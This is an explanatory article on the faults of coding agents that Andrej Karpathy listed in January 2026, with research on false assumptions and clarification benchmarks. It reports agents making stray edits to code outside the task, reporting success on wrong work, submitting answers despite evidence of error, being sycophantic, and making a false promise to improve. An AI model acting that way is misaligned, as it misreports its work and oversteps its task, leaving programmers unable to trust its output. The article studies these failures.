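# Weaknesses of coding agents listed in Andrej Karpathy's January 2026 notes

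## What Karpathy wrote and what kind of evidence it is

On 26 January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a long post on the social network X about several weeks of programming with AI agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Code. He wrote that agents now did about 80% of his coding. He also wrote that they still made assumptions without checking them, failed to ask questions, wrote far more code than the job required, and made edits that nobody had requested.

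Nearly 2 million people follow Karpathy on X, according to Fortune (2026). He took his doctorate at Stanford and was one of the eleven founders of OpenAI, according to *两个硅谷天才吵起来了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu. He went to Tesla in 2017, ran the vision side of Autopilot for five years, returned briefly to OpenAI, and then started an education company. In February 2025 he coined the phrase "vibe coding" for letting a model write a program and accepting the code without reading it. In the January notes he describes a different practice, in which he does read the code.

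### Coding agents and the tools around them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text, including code, by predicting what comes next. Many programmers first used such models as autocomplete, typing a few letters and having the model propose the rest of the line. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. The programmer Simon Willison defines coding agents by the same loop, in which a model writes code and tools then run or test it. An agent whose program crashes can therefore read the error message and try again with no human involved.

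Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Codex is OpenAI's. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, from December 2025, Karpathy highlighted that Claude Code runs on the user's computer, with the user's files and settings, whereas OpenAI had focused on agents in the cloud.

An IDE, or integrated development environment, is the editor in which a programmer reads, changes and runs code. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan for approval before it edits anything. An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is a text file of standing guidance that the agent reads at the start of a session. It might tell the agent to run the tests before finishing. A pull request is a set of code changes that someone submits for review before they become part of the project.

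### The notes of January 2026

Karpathy began with the change in his own routine. addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, quotes the sentence: he had gone from about 80% manual and autocomplete coding, with 20% agents, to "80% agent coding and 20% edits+touchups". The first mix was November 2025 and the second was December. He called it the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming. (Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, put his own share at 100%.)

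Karpathy's 80% is an estimate of how he works, not a share of lines of code, though people sometimes repeat it as one. When he recalled the flip in March, he described the ratio as "writing code myself versus just delegating to agents" (quoted in The AI Corner's *Andrej Karpathy*). If a programmer delegates four tasks in five, agents might write well over or well under 80% of the lines, depending on how big the tasks are and how much of the output is kept.

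He thought the cause was that agents, "Claude & Codex especially", had crossed a threshold of coherence around December. The timing fits the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model that many engineers were praising that winter. It came out at the end of November, as Briefly's *Ex-Tesla AI head has seen a 'phase shift in software engineering'* notes.

Then come the faults. In a thread that bigwheels (2026) started on the forum Hacker News, a reader copied out the whole paragraph. Karpathy opens it by dismissing two pieces of hype as too much for now: that programmers no longer need an IDE, and that they should run whole swarms of agents. Models still make mistakes and need watching, he goes on, but the mistakes have changed in kind. Agents no longer make simple syntax errors. They make "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". This is a mixed blessing,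 since a syntax error usually stops the program and announces itself, while a program with a conceptual error in it may run perfectly well and do the wrong thing. His list, in order:

1. Agents make wrong assumptions on the programmer's behalf and carry on without checking them, which he called the most common category.
2. They do not manage their own confusion: they ask for no clarification, point out no inconsistencies, present no tradeoffs, do not object when they should, and are still "a little too sycophantic", meaning too ready to agree with the user.
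3. They overcomplicate code and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), pile up abstractions, which are layers that hide detail behind a simpler interface, and leave behind dead code that nothing uses any more.
4. They sometimes change or remove comments and code that they dislike or do not understand well enough, even when these have nothing to do with the task.

Karpathy added that these problems persisted despite "a few simple attempts to fix it" through instructions in CLAUDE.md. Plan mode helped, but he wanted a lighter version that would not interrupt the work. He illustrated the third fault with an agent that writes 1,000 lines of brittle code. When the programmer asks whether it couldn't just do the obvious thing instead, the agent immediately agrees and cuts the code to 100 lines. The agent in this example was able to write the shorter version but did so only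 after a person prompted it.

Karpathy nonetheless called agents "a net huge improvement" and said he could hardly imagine going back to manual coding. *LLM Coding Notes*, a reader's summary of the whole post, includes two of his reasons: agents keep trying where a person would have given up, and he could now write programs that previously weren't worth writing or that he had lacked the knowledge to write. He still kept an IDE open beside the agents and told others to watch them "like a hawk" on any code they cared about.

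Karpathy was more pessimistic about other people's output, and expected 2026 to be the year of the "slopacolypse", a flood of low-quality AI-generated material across GitHub, Substack, arXiv, X, Instagram and digital media generally. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he also expected plenty of "AI hype productivity theater" alongside real improvements. In October, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* had already quoted his fear of "mountains of slop accumulating across software".

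GitHub's figures for 2026, which Willison reproduces, are consistent with Karpathy's forecast of slop but don't confirm it, because they measure activity rather than quality. They show commits (saved sets of changes) more than tripling to 7.38 billion a month and new repositories doubling to 30.3 million a month. The increase in commits could come from slop or from a great many people starting to write useful software.

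### What he had said in October

Three months before the notes, Karpathy said in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work", a remark that was widely quoted. The Decoder contrasted it with the January post and reported a dramatic reversal.

There was a reversal, but that line is poor evidence for it. At that point in the transcript Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy is discussing what it would take for an agent to do the job of an employee or intern. It would need to remember what people told it and operate a computer as an office worker would, and he thought this was about a decade off. A minute earlier, he had called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. Willison (2025) noticed at the time that Karpathy was using "agent" in this broader sense. Karpathy does not retract the claim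 about employees in the January notes.

His opinion of agents on his own code did change. He had just released nanochat, which covers every step of building a small ChatGPT-style model in about 8,000 lines of code, mostly Python. He had tried Claude Code and Codex on it and found them "net unhelpful", and Patel asked him why.

In Karpathy's main example, the coding models kept trying to get him to use Distributed Data Parallel (DDP), a ready-made wrapper in PyTorch, the library he was using. Nanochat trains its model on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor works out its own corrections to the model, known as gradients, which have to be combined before the next step. DDP does this, but Karpathy didn't need it because he had written his own synchronisation routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the corrections. "They kept thinking I'm writing normal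 code, and I'm not," he told Patel, and he blamed their having too much memory of how people on the internet usually do things.

He also complained that the models wrapped his code in try-catch statements to guard against errors he had already assumed would not occur. He said they treated a teaching project as a production system, bloated it, spoiled its style and called deprecated APIs (functions whose maintainers advise against using them). He found it tiresome to type out in English what he wanted when he could go to the right spot in the file, type a few letters and let autocomplete finish. He did find agents useful for boilerplate, such as nanochat's report generator, and for rewriting the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into pieces for the model) in Rust. He knew Rust less well, but he had a Python version he fully understood and tests to check the new one against.

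Karpathy's January notes repeat his October complaint about bloat almost word for word. The complaint about misreading recurs in a different form. In October the models did not understand his custom routine and pushed the standard one, while in January they were removing code and comments they did not understand. The DDP episode could also count as a wrong assumption, in which case the top item on the January list had already appeared in October.

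The January paragraph doesn't mention the deprecated APIs or the defensive try-catch statements. Their absence is weak evidence that agents had stopped producing them, because part of the list ends in "etc." and needless error handling could easily count as overcomplication. Karpathy had also reversed his complaint about typing English, and was now, a bit sheepishly, "mostly programming in English".

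Karpathy's answer about nanochat doesn't mention several of the January faults, including agents' failure to ask questions or raise objections, their sycophancy, and the dead code they leave. This difference doesn't show that models had got worse in these ways. In October he told Patel that autocomplete was his "sweet spot", and nobody expects autocomplete to raise an objection. An agent's failure to ask or object starts to matter only when a programmer hands over whole tasks. So this part of the list probably reflects a change in Karpathy's habits at least as much as a change in the models.

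The same doubt applies to his reversal. The agents may have improved between October and December, or he may have given them easier work. By his own account, nanochat was a hard case, because the code was unusual and everything in it had to be "very precisely arranged". Huxiu traces his change of mind to a weekend project, in which an agent took about half an hour to build a dashboard for analysing video from his home cameras. That is much closer to the boilerplate he had already praised agents for in October. If much of his December work was like this, some of the improvement he saw came from the choice of project.

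By March 2026, Karpathy had built autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat, according to Willison. Agents had become useful on a project where he had found them useless five months earlier. In February, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks".

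### How much weight the notes can bear

Karpathy did not work for Anthropic when he praised Claude Code in the notes. He announced on 19 May 2026, almost four months later, that he was joining the company's pretraining team, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In late March, the podcast *No Priors* still introduced him as the founder of Eureka Labs, his education company.

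The list is still one expert's impression, formed over a few weeks on projects he had chosen himself. Karpathy did not report how many sessions he ran, what share went wrong, or which model made which mistake. He described frequency and severity only in words, calling wrong assumptions the most common category and saying that agents are "a little" too sycophantic and "sometimes" make stray edits. His example of 1,000 lines that shrink to 100 is an illustration, so it does not show that agents typically write ten times too much code.

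The list also contains only the mistakes he caught. Dead code and deleted comments are easy to see in an IDE, but a wrong assumption is harder to spot when the program still runs. If he missed some wrong assumptions, they are more common than he thought, and he already ranked them first.

Karpathy's verdict of a "net huge improvement" is less reliable than his list of faults. Huxiu cites a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had sped them up. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure does not carry over to the agents of December 2025. Developers might still misjudge their speed with the newer agents, though, and Karpathy's verdict is an impression. He partly concedes this. According to *Karpathy on Claude Code*, another reader's outline of the post, he wrote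 that he did not know how to measure the speedup and that the main effect was doing more. This problem affects the list of faults much less, because a programmer can see that an agent has deleted his comment without measuring how long the work took.

It is harder to judge how far other people should expect the same faults. Zvi Mowshowitz presumed in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's bar for "not slop" is very high and that his problems are unusually hostile to models. If so, someone building an ordinary website would meet fewer of these faults, or mind them less. On the other hand, addyo suspects that the move to 80% suits new or personal projects better than old codebases, where an agent has far more existing code to misread and more people depend on the parts it wasn't supposed to touch.

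The notes describe the models of one winter, and Karpathy's later remarks suggest that the faults have faded unevenly. According to gu-log, a site that summarises posts, he reported that the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, still deleted comments and ignored CLAUDE.md, though it was useful under supervision. In a talk that spring, which Dubach covers in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he could not remember when he had last corrected the model, but he still called its code bloated and its abstractions brittle. On 9 June, three weeks after joining Anthropic, he wrote of Claude Fable 5 that he felt "working software increasingly comes out on a tap".

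## Wrong assumptions that the agent does not check

Karpathy ranked wrong assumptions as the most common mistake on his list. Almost every feature request leaves out some detail. The agent has to fill the gap, so it picks a plausible answer, often without telling the programmer that it made a choice, and then writes more code that relies on that answer. If the agent also writes the tests, it bases them on the same understanding of the task, so they tend to contain the same mistake and pass.

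The agent could ask the programmer instead, and the next section covers how often agents do. But in many cases the answer is already in the code or the documentation.

### The MenuGen payment error

One of Karpathy's favourite examples comes from MenuGen, a web app he built with Claude. Given a photo of a restaurant menu, it shows pictures of the dishes. Users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a company that processes online payments, so the app has to work out which user each payment belongs to. Claude wrote code that matched each Stripe payment to the Google account with the same email address.

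That works until somebody uses two addresses. Take an invented user called Maya:

1. Maya signs in to MenuGen with her Google account, maya@home.example. The app creates an account under that address, with zero credits.
2. She clicks to buy 20 credits, and the app sends her to Stripe's checkout page. The page has its own email field, and she types maya@work.example because she wants the receipt there.
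3. Stripe charges her card and notifies MenuGen that maya@work.example has paid for 20 credits.
4. MenuGen searches its accounts for maya@work.example, finds none, and has nowhere to put the credits.

Maya has paid, but her balance is still zero. The program hasn't crashed, and Stripe has correctly recorded a successful payment. If a colleague had signed up to MenuGen with the work address, that colleague would have received Maya's credits.

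A permanent user ID prevents this. When Maya first signs in, the app gives her account a number that never changes, say 4821. She is logged in when she clicks to buy, so the app can attach 4821 to the order it sends to Stripe. Stripe returns the number when it confirms the payment, and the app adds 20 credits to account 4821. Maya can enter any email address at the checkout because the app doesn't use it to match the payment to her account.

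The obvious test would not have caught the original mistake. It would create a user with the address test@example.com, simulate a payment from the same address, and confirm that the credits arrive. A test with two different addresses would fail, but anyone who thinks to write it has already noticed the problem. Trying the app by hand doesn't help much either, since a developer would probably enter the same address in both places.

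Karpathy caught the error himself. According to gu-log, Claude responded to his correction with an apology and a new version that used unique user IDs. It also promised to do this correctly in future, which Karpathy called "just gaslighting". (A model doesn't learn from a conversation unless something saves the lesson for the next one.)

It's debatable whether the gap in the request was to blame. In *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), the hoctroviet blog's transcript of a talk he gave that April, Karpathy says that the programmer has to ask for things like unique user IDs and let agents fill in the blanks. But Claude didn't need to learn any unusual preference of his here, because an experienced developer would know that customers can type any address at a checkout. Karpathy called the email matching "such a weird thing to do". In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), the summary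 of the talk that Karpathy had a model write describes it as "plausible code, but bad system design".

The example is also older than the talk in which Karpathy used it. According to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), he told the story on stage on 20 April 2026 and presented it as the kind of mistake that agents "still" make. But he had already described the error in his blog post *Vibe coding MenuGen*, which a reader's memo of the same title linked to in July 2025. The mistake therefore came from a model released well before the December improvement he reported. The example explains the fault clearly, but it is weak evidence of how often the agents of 2026 make this mistake.

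### How often agents are wrong about the code

In a more recent study, *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (October 2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for false beliefs in agents' chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. Commercial developers usually hide this text, so the researchers used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: DeepSeek V3.2 and V4.1-Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B and 3.8-27B. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic changes to existing software projects.

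That gave 400 attempts. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, extract every checkable statement about the task, such as what a function returns or what the finished program must do. It extracted 76,537 claims, or about 191 per attempt. An agent running on the same model then investigated each claim in a fresh copy of the project, without seeing the original agent's patch (its code changes). It judged 11.2% of the claims to be false. The researchers checked a sample of those verdicts by hand and agreed with 86.3% of them, so they put the true rate at 9.6% or more. The rate could be higher because they did not search for false claims that the checking agent had missed.

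Claims about how the existing code behaved were wrong 13.5% of the time, and claims that a particular fix would work were wrong 14.7% of the time, compared with 5.5% for claims about what the task required. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to where the agent gets its answer. It can usually read a requirement in the task description, but it has to infer how the existing code behaves from the parts it has read, and a claim about a fix is a prediction about code that doesn't exist yet.

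The 5.5% figure probably underestimates the rate in everyday use. SWE-bench Pro describes the required behaviour in detail, which people mostly don't do when they type requests to Claude Code. If someone types only "add payments", the agent has to assume far more. Even with the detailed descriptions, a third of the false claims that the researchers linked to defects were about the requirements.

In the sample the researchers checked by hand, more than half of the false claims (53.3%) referred to the right thing but misdescribed what it does. Only 11.3% referred to something wrong or nonexistent, which includes the hallucinated functions that people often associate with AI coding errors.

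The second kind is much harder to spot. If an agent calls a function that doesn't exist, the program usually stops with an error that gives the name and line, and a reviewer who searches the project for the name finds nothing. If the agent is wrong about what a real function does, the search finds the function and the call runs, so someone has to read the function, and perhaps the functions it calls, to find the mistake.

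In one task, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make the program Flipt reject invalid settings for Redis, a data store. The agent added a "validate" method to the Redis settings and claimed that Flipt would call it when loading its configuration. The loader validates only the top-level sections of the configuration, so it never called the new method, and Flipt kept accepting the invalid settings. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake because the method and the loader both exist and the claim connecting them sounds reasonable.

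Another case is close to what Karpathy described. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was working on NodeBB, a program for running online forums, and had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. In its reasoning it asked whether the tags should be case-sensitive and answered "Probably exact," but it didn't look in the project's code, where the answer was. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it. An ordinary user can therefore type LOCKED, which gets past the check because it doesn't match the reserved word "locked", and NodeBB then stores it as "locked".

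### Which wrong assumptions matter

Most of the false claims did no harm. Of the 212 successful attempts, 96.7% contained at least one. Sometimes the patch didn't depend on the claim, and sometimes the agent noticed the error in time. For example, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, but corrected the assumption after its own check failed.

The harmful claims were few, but Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 failed attempts to at least one false claim. To test whether these claims had caused the defects, they replayed each failed attempt to just before the agent submitted its work, told the agent the correct fact, and let it revise. They did this for 182 claims, and the agent fixed the related defect in 162 cases (89%), usually with a small edit.

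This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers knew which tests had failed and looked for the claim that caused each failure. A programmer supervising an agent doesn't have a list of failed tests to start from. In the failed attempts, only about one in 26 false claims led directly to a defect, and true claims far outnumbered the false ones.

Correcting a single claim also rescued the task in only 21 of the 182 cases, partly because other defects remained and partly because the tests didn't cover the behaviour that the agent had just repaired. NodeBB's tests, for instance, did not cover the LOCKED loophole. This is the same problem as in MenuGen, except that these tests came with the benchmark, so tests that the agent didn't write can also miss a wrong assumption.

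The newer models solved many more tasks than their predecessors, but they did not consistently make fewer false claims. DeepSeek solved 64 tasks, up from 43, and its rate of false claims fell from 13.3% to 10.1%. Qwen solved 61, up from 44, but its rate rose from 9.8% to 12.0%. Wang and colleagues think Qwen's rise mostly reflects harder questions, since the newer version reasons far more about how the existing code works, a subject where mistakes are common anyway. That seems largely right, because by their calculation the change in subject matter alone would have raised the rate to 11.7%.

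The study does not show how the leading commercial models would do. They are stronger than these four and may make fewer such mistakes, but outsiders can't count those mistakes in the same way because the models' reasoning is hidden.

### Why the agent reports success

An agent that has made a wrong assumption often reports that it has finished the job. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, offer an explanation based on the feedback agents get. In a study from April, they set up a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff. A coding agent had to carry out business tasks by writing and running scripts. In one task, two customers had each ordered chairs, with different deadlines and budgets, and the company had to keep a gross margin of at least 25%. After each attempt, a separate program compared the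 company's database with the correct result.

The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. On ten easy tasks, the agent with Claude reliably scored above 80%. Scores fell as the researchers added constraints, and some failures were odd. One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database had a country field for each vendor, but the agent wrote code that searched the vendor's name for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". This filter would accept a foreign firm with "Northern" in its name and reject an American firm whose name had none of the words.

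In another task, the agent had to scrap some LED boards with condensation damage. It concluded that boards with water damage must be in a fridge, so it searched the database for a fridge location. When it found none, it inferred that someone had already thrown the boards away. The boards were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. The lack of a fridge was some evidence that the first assumption was wrong, but the agent explained it with a second wrong assumption.

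The agent reported success in nearly every case, whether or not its work was correct. Ivanov and colleagues point out that a script with a misspelt field name or a bad import fails immediately and produces an error message, which the agent reads and acts on. But a script that orders from the wrong vendor runs without an error, because Odoo rejects badly formed requests but can't detect that the company wanted American suppliers.

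Karpathy's work on MenuGen had the same split between mistakes that trigger errors and mistakes that don't. Stripe's documentation gave him example code in JavaScript, but his app used TypeScript, a related language. Each time he pasted in a snippet, his editor flagged errors, and as Karpathy recalls, Claude resolved them after he told it to "fix errors" a few times. The email matching, in the same part of the project, triggered no error, so only a person who knew something about customers could see what was wrong with it.

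Ivanov and colleagues also suggest that training teaches models to make this mistake. Coding models learn from tasks in which tests pass and scripts run, so they may come to treat code that runs as a finished job. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model or by adding warnings about business errors to see whether the agent would respond. In the replays by Wang and colleagues, agents usually repaired the defect once somebody supplied the fact. This gives some support to the simpler half of the explanation, that agents lack information about the mistake. But the right answer is more helpful than a warning that something is wrong, so the replays don't show that a warning alone would be enough.

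### The map with missing states

Karpathy had a similar problem in November 2026 with a much newer model. In *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Karpathy spent seven hours running Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code to build a data map of the United States in the style of the strategy game *Civilization*. The agent wrote 45,000 lines of code, collected public data from 31 federal agencies, including the Census Bureau, and mapped it onto a grid of 25-kilometre hexagons. O'Shei estimates that connecting so many sources would normally take weeks.

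Karpathy noted that Claude had left out a few states and territories. O'Shei writes that it "quietly dropped" them, which is his description rather than Karpathy's, and doesn't name the missing places or explain how they were lost. The cause may have been inconsistent labels, though this is a guess. If one agency lists a territory by its full name and another uses a two-letter code, a program that keeps only matching rows will discard the territory without reporting an error. In that case, the agent would have assumed that all the agencies label places the same way, much as it had assumed in MenuGen that people use one email address.

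Midwest Frontier AI's *GIS with claude code and hallucinations* describes an attempt to have Claude map the federal court districts. The first version put counties in the wrong districts, which the author suspects happened because many states have counties with the same name. If so, the code repeated the MenuGen error by matching records on a label that isn't unique, although every American county has its own federal code number. Claude also began splitting South Carolina into an Eastern and a Western District. The state has a single district, which the earlier version had shown correctly. The author warns that someone who only wanted a nice-looking map might have accepted the change.

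Karpathy's map shows that a strong model from late 2026 can still leave things out of a large project, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. The omission was also easy to catch, since most Americans would notice a missing state. O'Shei points out that it is much harder to check whether every county-level figure matches the government's data, and nobody would spot a wrong one by looking at the map.

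## Not asking, not flagging conflicts and not objecting

The agent that wondered whether NodeBB's reserved tags were case-sensitive could have found the answer in the code. Often the answer exists only in the programmer's head, and then the agent has to ask. Karpathy's second complaint was that agents don't. He ran this together with several other failures, and it helps to separate them, because an agent can manage one and still fail at the next. Suppose someone who runs an online shop tells an agent to "archive old orders":

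- Noticing confusion: the agent registers that nothing in the request or the code says how old an order has to be.
- Asking a question: it asks, "Should I archive orders after 90 days or after a year?"
- Pointing out an inconsistency: it reports that the request says to delete archived orders, while the billing code says to keep every invoice for seven years.
- Presenting a tradeoff: it explains that moving old orders to a separate table would speed up the shop but complicate the yearly sales report.
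- Objecting: told to switch off a failing test so that the release can go out, it replies that the test has found a real bug.

Researchers have measured asking far more than the rest.

### Deciding when to ask

The most direct test is HiL-Bench, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026 (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*). It uses 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks in which the agent turns an English question into a query. Annotators altered the instructions so that each task contains three to five "blockers", which are gaps or conflicts that an agent can't resolve by itself. Of these blockers, 42% are missing values, such as what a parser should return when it fails, 36% are requests with several reasonable readings, and 22% are instructions that contradict each other.

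The annotators excluded gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a common default, such as three retries. Many of the blockers can be found only once the agent starts exploring, so a few routine questions at the start would not be enough. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the blockers from the task description alone and 61% when it could explore.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it had the damaged instructions and nobody to ask. In the second, it had all the missing information from the start. In the third and most important, it had the damaged instructions and an optional tool called ask_human. A separate language model behind the tool compared each question with the list of blockers. If the question targeted a blocker, the tool gave the answer. Otherwise, it returned "irrelevant question".

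An agent could find a lot of blockers by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of the task's blockers that those questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent working on a task with five blockers asks four questions, and three of them resolve a blocker each. Its precision is 3/4, or 75%, its recall is 3/5, or 60%, and its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 67%. Another agent asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers. Its recall is higher, at 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. An ordinary average of its precision and recall would be 44%, which is too high for an agent when 46 of its 50 questions resolved nothing.

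With full information, the four models in the main experiment solved 64–88% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, the best model solved 12%. (The paper's results table has slightly different figures, 67–85% and 9.4%.) On the database tasks, scores fell from 86–91% to at most 38%.

These pass rates make the models look worse at asking than they are. An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so one that resolved each blocker 70% of the time would pass a task with four blockers only about 24% of the time. Recall, the share of blockers resolved, is more informative, but it was still poor, ranging from 24% to 36% across the models in the software tasks.

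The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5 questions per software task, and 57% of them addressed a blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7, more than the average number of blockers, but only 26% addressed one. Karpathy's complaint that agents don't ask describes GPT-5.3-Codex well, whereas Claude asked often but mostly about the wrong things.

Claude also sometimes noticed a problem and did nothing about it. Trinh and colleagues classed 20 of its failures on the database tasks as pursuing the wrong goal or making things up. In eight of those, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, although it could have asked for help.

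Newer models do better on the paper's full leaderboard. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, up from 1% for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15%, up from 9% for its predecessor. But GPT-5.5 still left 45% of the software blockers unresolved.

### Asking too little and asking too much

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with models from the previous winter. They removed one or two pieces of information from each task and gave the agent a simulated user to question. On 100 altered coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts, Gemini 3 Pro in 12%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

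Having someone to ask raised the share of tasks GPT-5.2 solved from 69% to 91%. Sonnet solved 79% either way, presumably because it guessed well. Good guesses were often possible, since agents could reliably infer what was missing in 35 of the 100 tasks. HiL-Bench excludes gaps of that kind. Everyday requests probably contain a mixture of gaps that an agent can fill and ones it can't, so the usual harm from not asking should fall between the two results.

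Pu and colleagues also had a language model judge the attempts in which an agent asked a question, across coding, office and tool-use tasks. The judge flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of its attempts and too little in 21%. It flagged Gemini 3 Flash for asking too much in 8% and too little in 31%. An instruction to ask more questions would therefore help Gemini 3 Flash but make GPT-5.2 more annoying.

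The same model can also ask much more often on some kinds of task than on others. Sonnet asked in 73% of its attempts at tool-use tasks, which involve looking things up across several services, but in only 11% of its attempts at coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models ask less when coding because they have learned a lot about ordinary engineering practice and can nearly always make a plausible guess.

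In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC ran 100 sessions of simulated office work per model. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, but the 52% figure doesn't measure whether its questions were needed. Pu and colleagues had recorded much higher rates for the same models on office tasks from the same benchmark: 87%, 79% and 32%. The order of the models therefore seems fairly stable, but the rates depend heavily on the setup.

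Gulati and colleagues also tested how late an answer can arrive and still help, by inserting the missing information at fixed points in the agent's work without waiting for it to ask. On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, and agents that never learned it succeeded 40% of the time. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped. Agents in the office sessions first asked much later than ideal, on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Sonnet.

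In their coding results, even late answers helped. Agents that learned the goal of a coding task 10% of the way through succeeded 86% of the time, those that learned it 90% of the way through 71%, and those that never learned it 46%. This contradicts their summary, which also states that any answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer. The sample is small (21 combinations of model and task), but the result makes sense, since an agent can usually rewrite code it has just written.

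Still, agents should not necessarily ask whenever they are unsure. A programmer who hands over a task wants to do something else in the meantime. Each question pauses the agent until the programmer comes back, and the programmer has to remember what the task was about. Pu and colleagues tested how far an agent adjusts to this by changing what they told Sonnet 4.5 about its user. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. The answers raised the average score by 25.6 points for the waiting user and 16.7 for the executive, so the 142 extra questions added about nine points.

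Whether the extra questions are worth asking depends on what they prevent. Most programmers would happily answer one more question to avoid giving a customer's credits to someone else, but would be less happy to answer one about the wording of an error message.

### When agents have to ask first

The latest study, *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), turned 100 jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000, into tests for coding agents. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then builds the software without further contact. The agent is told to clarify the important details, so the benchmark measures how well agents ask questions, whereas HiL-Bench also measures whether they choose to ask.

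When the questions end, the researchers copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, and the implementation score is the percentage of tasks in which the program passes every test. In the other, the agent answers questions about what the client wants, and its answers determine the clarification score, with half marks for partly correct ones. Because the runs are separate, these questions can't give the agent hints about what to build.

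| Model | Implementation score (%) | Clarification score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 |

With only 100 tasks, the order at the top is uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's implementation score runs from 58% to 76%, which includes the scores of the next two models. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the requirements and the tests, which may have favoured it slightly.

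Li and colleagues tested how much the questions helped by running two of the weaker models under different conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without any contact with the client, 49% when it could ask questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed somewhat more than half of the gap between working from the incomplete request alone and having the complete requirements.

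The agents lost much of the remainder by ending the conversation too early. Across the nine models, the client had fully explained an average of only 34–54% of the hidden requirements when the agent stopped asking. The simulated client only answers questions, so a human client who volunteers information would probably reveal more. Misunderstanding was a smaller problem, as the agents wrongly described 3–6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

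One result seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where agents needed to ask questions as they worked. When Li and colleagues let the same two models keep asking questions while they coded, Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up their old assumptions with the client's newer answers. The type of project probably matters too, because new software has little existing code to discover, while in HiL-Bench agents can't see many of the blockers until they have read the project. For new software, at least, the result favours settling the requirements before coding starts, which plan mode also encourages.

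### Training agents to ask better questions

Trinh and colleagues partly blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. In these, agents mostly get complete instructions and have nobody to ask, and an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that checked. If the problem is a lack of practice, training should help, and some evidence suggests that it does.

They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model, with a reward of 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more precise questions, found more blockers and solved more of the 30 tasks held out for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. However,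 thirty tasks is a small test, and the method needs a list of blockers for every training task.

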